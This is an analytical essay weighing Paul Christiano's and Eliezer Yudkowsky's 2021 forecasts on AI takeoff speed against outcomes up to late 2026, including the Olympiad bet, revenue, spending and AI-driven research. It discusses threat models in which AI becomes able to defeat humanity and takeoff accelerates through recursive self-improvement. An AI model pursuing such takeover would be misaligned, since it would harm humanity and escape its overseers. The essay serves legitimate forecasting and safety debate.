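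Neither man could expect to learn much from the bet. If Christiano's 8% was right, he had a 92% chance of gaining 0.13 bits of evidence and an 8% chance of losing one bit, for an average gain of 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, Yudkowsky's average gain was 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take 20 to 25 independent bets to produce one bit on average, which is why Christiano wanted a bigger portfolio. He had suggested one with eight events in the original thread. If he gave each event a 4% chance, Yudkowsky gave each 12%, and none happened, the odds would double in Christiano's favour.

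One commenter thought even a full bit was far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggested weights to a footnote. Both men's odds were also lower than other people's. An early trader on the prediction market bet its price down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who gave 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, more than Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano.

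Christiano wrote in advance that an AI gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. That was a fair description of theorem proving in 2022. By 2025 the winning systems were general language models from two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, so the field's neglect no longer explains the result. The gold medal is good evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence for a jump, because DeepMind had missed gold by one point a year earlier.

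### Christiano's five-year guesses

Christiano made other predictions in November 2021 that have now reached their five-year deadline. His median guess was that automated solvers would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad shortlist, excluding geometry and one family of inequalities. The organisers choose the six contest problems from this shortlist. Nobody has published a score on exactly the set he described, but results on the contest problems give a good indication. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems in 2024, two years before the deadline, so Christiano's guess was much too low. He wrote before the 2025 contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

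His forecast that theorem proving would still be below human level looked reasonable even after the gold medals. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) also quoted that July, said there was obviously no clear sign that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Litt noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, though he allowed that AI might soon overcome the obstacles.

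Sixteen months later, in November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI. The month before, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of approximate computation, along with a computer-checkable version. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. Mathematicians had failed to solve either problem for decades or longer, so Christiano was clearly wrong about theorem proving.

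Christiano did better on automated research, where he had made the same forecast. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and matches or beats skilled people on many of METR's well-defined research tasks. But Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters have some of the shortest timelines in the field, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, Christiano's guess was correct at its deadline with a year or less to spare.

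### From novice to beyond the best

Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human range ever faster, and Christiano expected this to take years rather than decades. Progress in mathematics fits both predictions. In early 2021, language models failed nearly all of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and less than six years later, by late 2026, AI was settling famous research problems.

The older examples are less clear, because the time programs took to cross the human range depends on where that range begins. A chess program first entered human tournaments in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. Go programs had been improving slowly since 1980, so they also took decades to cross the full range. The shortening Yudkowsky had in mind appears only if the range begins at strong amateur level. Go programs crossed that narrower range in about four years, while chess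 programs took nearly twenty. Driving does not fit the pattern. Driverless cars first completed a long desert course in 2005, and twenty years later companies were still extending their services from city to city.

Yudkowsky was therefore right about how mathematics would compare with chess, though his trend does not hold for every skill. The outcome gives little reason to favor either man's view over the other's, because a passage of five or six years is short enough to fit Yudkowsky's view and is also what Christiano predicted.

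### The Turing test

Neither man expected AI to pass the full Turing test this early. In this test, a judge chats in writing with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36%.

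The judges were students and paid online volunteers, and five minutes gave them little time to probe for weaknesses. People who speak of the full test usually mean something much harder. A well-known bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, for example, requires three judges to interview each candidate for two hours. The 2025 experiment shows that AI passes a short, casual version, but it does not settle the forecast. Even a full pass would be little help in judging which man was the better forecaster, since both would have been surprised.

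### Revenue, chips and spending

Christiano was far more willing than Yudkowsky to make numerical forecasts about business. In their November conversation, he answered several questions about 2024 off the top of his head, and elsewhere in the discussions he roughly projected the paths of coding assistants and the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Christiano's forecast in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Coding assistants earn under $10 million a year, then double yearly | Anthropic's Claude Code alone passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026 |
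| Nvidia declines in relative terms | Nvidia became the world's most valuable company and passed $5 trillion in October 2025 |
| One chance in three that Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 | Tesla's system still needed an attentive driver |
| If Tesla fails, a 10% chance that its rival Waymo covers about half of big US cities | Waymo served the public in three large urban areas at the end of 2024 |
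| Good real-time machine translation by 2024, at about one cent a word | OpenAI's GPT-4o translated live speech in 2024, and text cost under a hundredth of a cent a word |

In both of his forecasts about cars, the outcome he thought more likely happened. Translation was about as good as he expected and much cheaper. He was badly wrong about coding and Nvidia. Revenue of $10 million in 2021, doubling every year, would reach $320 million in 2026. Claude Code's revenue was about eight times that, although this figure is annualized from a recent month. To reach it from $10 million, revenue must have doubled every six or seven months.

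These errors do not help Yudkowsky much. He gave no competing figures, so there is no ratio of probabilities to calculate. Where Christiano guessed too low, the actual results also fit his broader view that large earnings would come early.

Spending gives a clearer test because Yudkowsky conceded in advance that projects above $50 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would favour Christiano. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, and named AGI as one of its aims. Announced plans can shrink, and data centres also serve paying customers, but investment on this scale is already under way. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on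 track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. This should count in Christiano's favour, though neither man gave odds on it.

One contributor to the online debate proposed a way to turn revenue into a score. The proposal assumes that, on the fast-takeoff view, general AI systems might be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when takeoff begins, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue passing $10 billion without a takeoff would rule out three of the six steps. On the fast-takeoff view, this had a 50% chance, so a gradualist who was nearly sure of it gains one bit. OpenAI's revenue alone passed $10 billion in 2025, so by this calculation Christiano gained as much from AI revenue as he lost on the Olympiad. The result depends heavily on the assumed range, which Yudkowsky never endorsed. If the range began at $1 billion, a gradualist would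 gain only 0.4 bits when revenue passed $10 billion.

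## How both sides have read the record since 2022

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was already claiming that events had supported his views, though he usually compared himself with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two had debated the speed of takeoff online in 2008. Hanson expected many firms to develop and trade specialised knowledge and tools, so that no single project could pull far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might overtake the rest of the world. In a comment under the September log, he wrote that he had done better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He scorned people who had believed Hanson and were then shocked by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, but he put Christiano in a "more clueful class".

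The claim is about half right. Today's leading models are general learners, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's. But they came from large companies with enormous computing power, and the leading rivals remain close to one another in capability, much as Hanson expected.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted the 2008 debate against Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022). Garfinkel also listed older failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was about 20 at the time, and neither forecast is strong evidence about jumps in machine learning. The 2008 debate is more relevant because it concerned the same question as the 2021 one.

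A defender of Yudkowsky complained that some critics applied a double standard, accepting Garfinkel's list of failed qualitative predictions as a track record but refusing to count successful ones because they weren't numerical. The complaint is fair, and it applies to both camps, since the Olympiad bet is almost the only case where Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave numbers.

### Yudkowsky on GPT-4

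Yudkowsky made his clearest admissions in response to GPT-4. About two weeks after its release in March 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the model was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had thought this kind of technology would get to. He said it had been very hard to predict how quickly models would gain ability as they grew. He also thought it more likely than not that GPT-5 would not end the world.

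He went further in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, an interview with Lex Fridman from the same period. Fridman asked whether there might be a phase shift after which general intelligence was unmistakable, and Yudkowsky replied, "I was expecting more of that." He had imagined several separate discoveries on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind the GPT models), the last of which would produce something clearly general. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably put about 20 times as much computing power into much the same design, and the result was on the threshold, "neither here nor there".

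One listener took this remark as an admission that events looked more like a slow takeoff than Yudkowsky had expected. That reading is reasonable for the period before AI reaches human-level ability. Yudkowsky did not withdraw his view of what happens afterwards, but the remark weakens the idea that a system either has a core of generality or lacks one.

The argument over that core has since turned to how far training in one skill improves others. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post by the pseudonymous writer lc, points out that companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular tasks, and that the skills trained this way improve much faster than the rest. If training had reached a compact core that worked everywhere, much of that spending would be unnecessary. A commenter replied that each new generation of models still improves in all areas, so a model that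 becomes a better software engineer also becomes a better lawyer. Nobody in the exchange had figures for how much of the gain carries over to other skills, though lc was sure the laboratories had measured it.

### What Christiano and Ngo concluded

Christiano gave his reading of the record in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), a response to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed with much of the list. He wrote that most intellectuals wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition. He expected the change to take years rather than decades, with "a real chance that it's months".

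Christiano still rejected Yudkowsky's prediction of sharp capability gains. He thought Yudkowsky applied the comparison with primate evolution poorly, and that his claims about takeoff speed were probably already wrong quantitatively. He added that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people who thought more like Christiano. But nobody had placed those bets, so Christiano was claiming the same kind of retrospective credit that he objected to Yudkowsky claiming.

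Christiano's other complaint has held up better. He wrote that Yudkowsky identifies considerations that matter in the long run, then asserts without argument that they will matter soon. Christiano found this track record "impossible to assess" because considerations that have not mattered yet can always start to matter later. He named two views that could be checked and considered both wrong. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and he had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

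Ngo agreed with many of these points in a comment on the essay. He thought Yudkowsky had excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but that they were so abstract that they left out the details solutions would depend on. He also returned to his 2021 doubt about the concepts. Yudkowsky had told him many times how hard they were to explain, and Ngo thought that someone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain.

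One especially accurate prediction in Christiano's essay was that early transformative AI would train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, with many humans involved at first. He wrote this five months before ChatGPT appeared, and as lc notes, it describes well how companies trained and used coding agents in 2026. After checking "AGI Ruin" point by point, lc concluded that four years of progress had matched Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's, and that the sharp gain Yudkowsky expected had not yet come.

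Commenters disputed how much better other forecasters had done than Yudkowsky. One argued that hardly anyone except Christiano had predicted the path of AI progress well, and that even Christiano had only a modest lead over Yudkowsky and had lost their Olympiad bet. Another replied that several people, himself included, had endorsed Christiano's predictions at the time. lc then softened a sentence that had described Yudkowsky as surrounded by successful forecasters.

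Neither man has made much of the Olympiad result. Before the 2025 contest, Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold, which hosted the market on the bet, that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled and hoped they would write it up. They do not appear to have published a joint account. Christiano attributed part of his error to a common tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He had thought a traditional theorem prover was most likely to win and a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics. He also noted, correctly, that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they differed most, though Christiano had invited him to pick anything.

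### Christiano's new odds on takeoff

The most surprising later statement from the gradualist side comes second-hand, from the commenter who called Christiano's lead modest and who had spoken to him a few days earlier, in the spring of 2026. According to the commenter, Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within one. In 2021 he had given the fast outcome about 30%. If the report is accurate, he now thinks his original forecast is more likely to be wrong than right.

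This does not necessarily mean that he expects a jump. Suppose world output grows by 5% a year for several years, then by 50% the next year and 500% the year after. The fastest four years of growth before the final year multiply output by 1.05³ × 1.5, or about 1.74, so output does not double over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test even if every new AI were only a little better than the last.

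Christiano can therefore keep his view of how technology improves while giving up much of the reassurance that came with it. In 2021 he expected a few years of obvious warning in the economic figures before the explosion. In this scenario most of that warning would be missing, and he would have moved a long way towards Yudkowsky on that point.

### Predicting the end point without the path

Yudkowsky's main defence is that the end point is easier to predict than the path. His favourite comparison is with a rocket, since someone may know where it will land without being able to plot its course. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which he wrote with MIRI president Nate Soares, opens with a similar distinction between easy and hard predictions. Its example is an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will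 go.

This principle is sound, and it protects him from some criticism. If his theory makes no predictions about the years before AI becomes superhuman, then smooth progress in those years is not evidence against it. For the same reason, the jumps seen with AlphaGo and GPT-3 don't support it either.

If Yudkowsky's view is read as making large jumps more likely, then years without one count against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his view gives a 30% chance of a large jump in any year and Christiano's gives 10%. A year with a jump is then log₂(30/10), or about 1.6 bits, of evidence for Yudkowsky, and a year without one is log₂(90/70), or about 0.36 bits, for Christiano. Five years without a jump would give Christiano about 1.8 bits, slightly more than Yudkowsky would gain from one jump like AlphaGo. Other numbers would change these amounts, but a year without a jump favors Christiano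 whenever Yudkowsky's view gives jumps a higher probability than Christiano's does.

Yudkowsky can still cite AlphaGo, but only as proof that a large jump is possible. That doesn't refute Christiano, who had only called such jumps rare. GPT-3 supports Yudkowsky's case even less, because he had not clearly predicted it. He wrote in 2021 that Dario Amodei deserved some credit for having clearly predicted both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

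Yudkowsky's defenders have sometimes gone beyond the claim that the path of AI progress is unpredictable. One wrote that Yudkowsky expected the field to get choppier as AI approached superhuman ability, and that he had offered to bet against a whole portfolio of Christiano's predictions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that this offer leaves all the concrete forecasting to Christiano. Turner thought Yudkowsky's view implied either no unusual near-term predictions or only ones too vague to bet on. The expectation of choppiness is at least a real prediction, but it has done badly so far. Progress on the broad measures sped up after 2024, but the steps between leading models stayed small.

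lc offered another answer to the rocket comparison. Some of the people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the landing site also predicted the course fairly well, and they cited those predictions in their arguments with him. An onlooker has to consider that they may understand the mechanics better. This is a good reason to give their views more weight, though it falls short of showing that they are right about superhuman AI, which nobody has yet observed.

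Reviewers of the 2025 book pointed to the same weakness. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book still relied on a sudden intelligence explosion but hardly defended the idea. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism and thought that gradual progress would give people chances to learn from weaker systems. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. In his view, AI will at some point become able to defeat humanity however slowly it improves, and safety methods must work the first time people use them on such a system.

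A commenter on lc's post put the same idea in terms of model versions. The danger could stay near zero through several steady upgrades and then rise steeply after one more of ordinary size. This reply is coherent, and it means the warning doesn't depend on jumps in ability. But someone who relies on it can no longer cite AlphaGo as evidence for the warning.

### Finding a smooth curve afterwards

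Christiano's defence has the opposite problem. Almost any history looks smooth on some graph, as Yudkowsky objected in 2021, so a gradualist needs to have named the measure beforehand. Yudkowsky told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect was not enough.

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index, two of the measures that show the steadiest progress, both date from 2025, long after Christiano made his case. Their trends up to 2025 are weak evidence for him, because researchers tend to keep measures that show a clear trend. Results after publication are a fairer test. Time horizons rose faster than the original trend line, but without a single jump equal to several years of progress.

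The measures that people named in advance support Christiano less well. Cotra had the MATH benchmark in mind in 2021, and Minerva reached a score on it three years earlier than professional forecasters had predicted. The Olympiad gold also came in a year when Christiano thought it unlikely. His own test, based on world output, remains undecided because output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Investment is the strongest evidence for his view, because he and Yudkowsky agreed beforehand that spending on a huge scale would favour it. One participant in the later online debate argued that this spending should move people somewhat towards expecting a slower takeoff, since a theory in which AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman within two weeks gives no reason to expect it. They did not think this falsified the fast view.

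### A threshold in AI research

Both camps can still say that the decisive period lies ahead, when AI takes over AI research. Yudkowsky uses his nuclear-pile argument to place a sharp threshold there. Christiano denied in 2022 that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, because AI will get better at research gradually. But he also expected AI to go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. Both views therefore imply a modest effect on research at first and a very large one later, but they differ on the period in between. On Christiano's view, AI should noticeably speed up research for years before doubling its pace. On Yudkowsky's, AI could have little effect until it suddenly takes off.

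The reports from 2026 conflict. According to Decrypt (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

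The two statements may be compatible. AI can do a large share of the work behind a new model while the overall rate of improvement stays the same, especially if each further gain is harder to find. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with an earlier trend, and the executive's interview does not.

The AI Futures Project reached a more dramatic conclusion that November, estimating that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This was the group's main reason for shortening its timelines. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group had previously predicted too large a speed-up. By its own earlier estimate, the speed-up had reached only 17% of what its *AI 2027* scenario predicted for that point, while laboratory revenue had reached 80%. The new estimate suggests that AI has begun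 to speed up research, but it covers only one company and does not show how the effect has changed from year to year.

The order of events favours Christiano more clearly. He understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions in other fields, and he thought this order was mostly unjustified. At least in mathematics, superhuman work came first. By November 2026 AI had settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, while its effect on the pace of AI research was still small enough for experts to argue about.

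A small effect today is still weak evidence of how abrupt the later stages will be. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast with half the work automated, ten times with 90%, and a hundred times with 99%. Most of the acceleration arrives near the end, even if *f* rises steadily. One of lc's commenters argued similarly that sharp turns have not come because people are still the bottleneck.

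By the same arithmetic, a limited supply of chips could prevent an explosion. If experiments take up a fifth of the work and the chip supply keeps them from going faster, research can run at most five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff would need AI to get around that limit, for example by finding methods that require far fewer experiments.

A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay for LessWrong's review of 2022, expected gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence. The commenter saw the main difficulty as stopping at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet much more capable than people. Christiano's plans depend on that stage lasting long enough for such systems to help make their successors safe. The smooth record since 2021 cannot show how long that stage will last,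 because no laboratory has yet reported an AI that does all the work of research without people.
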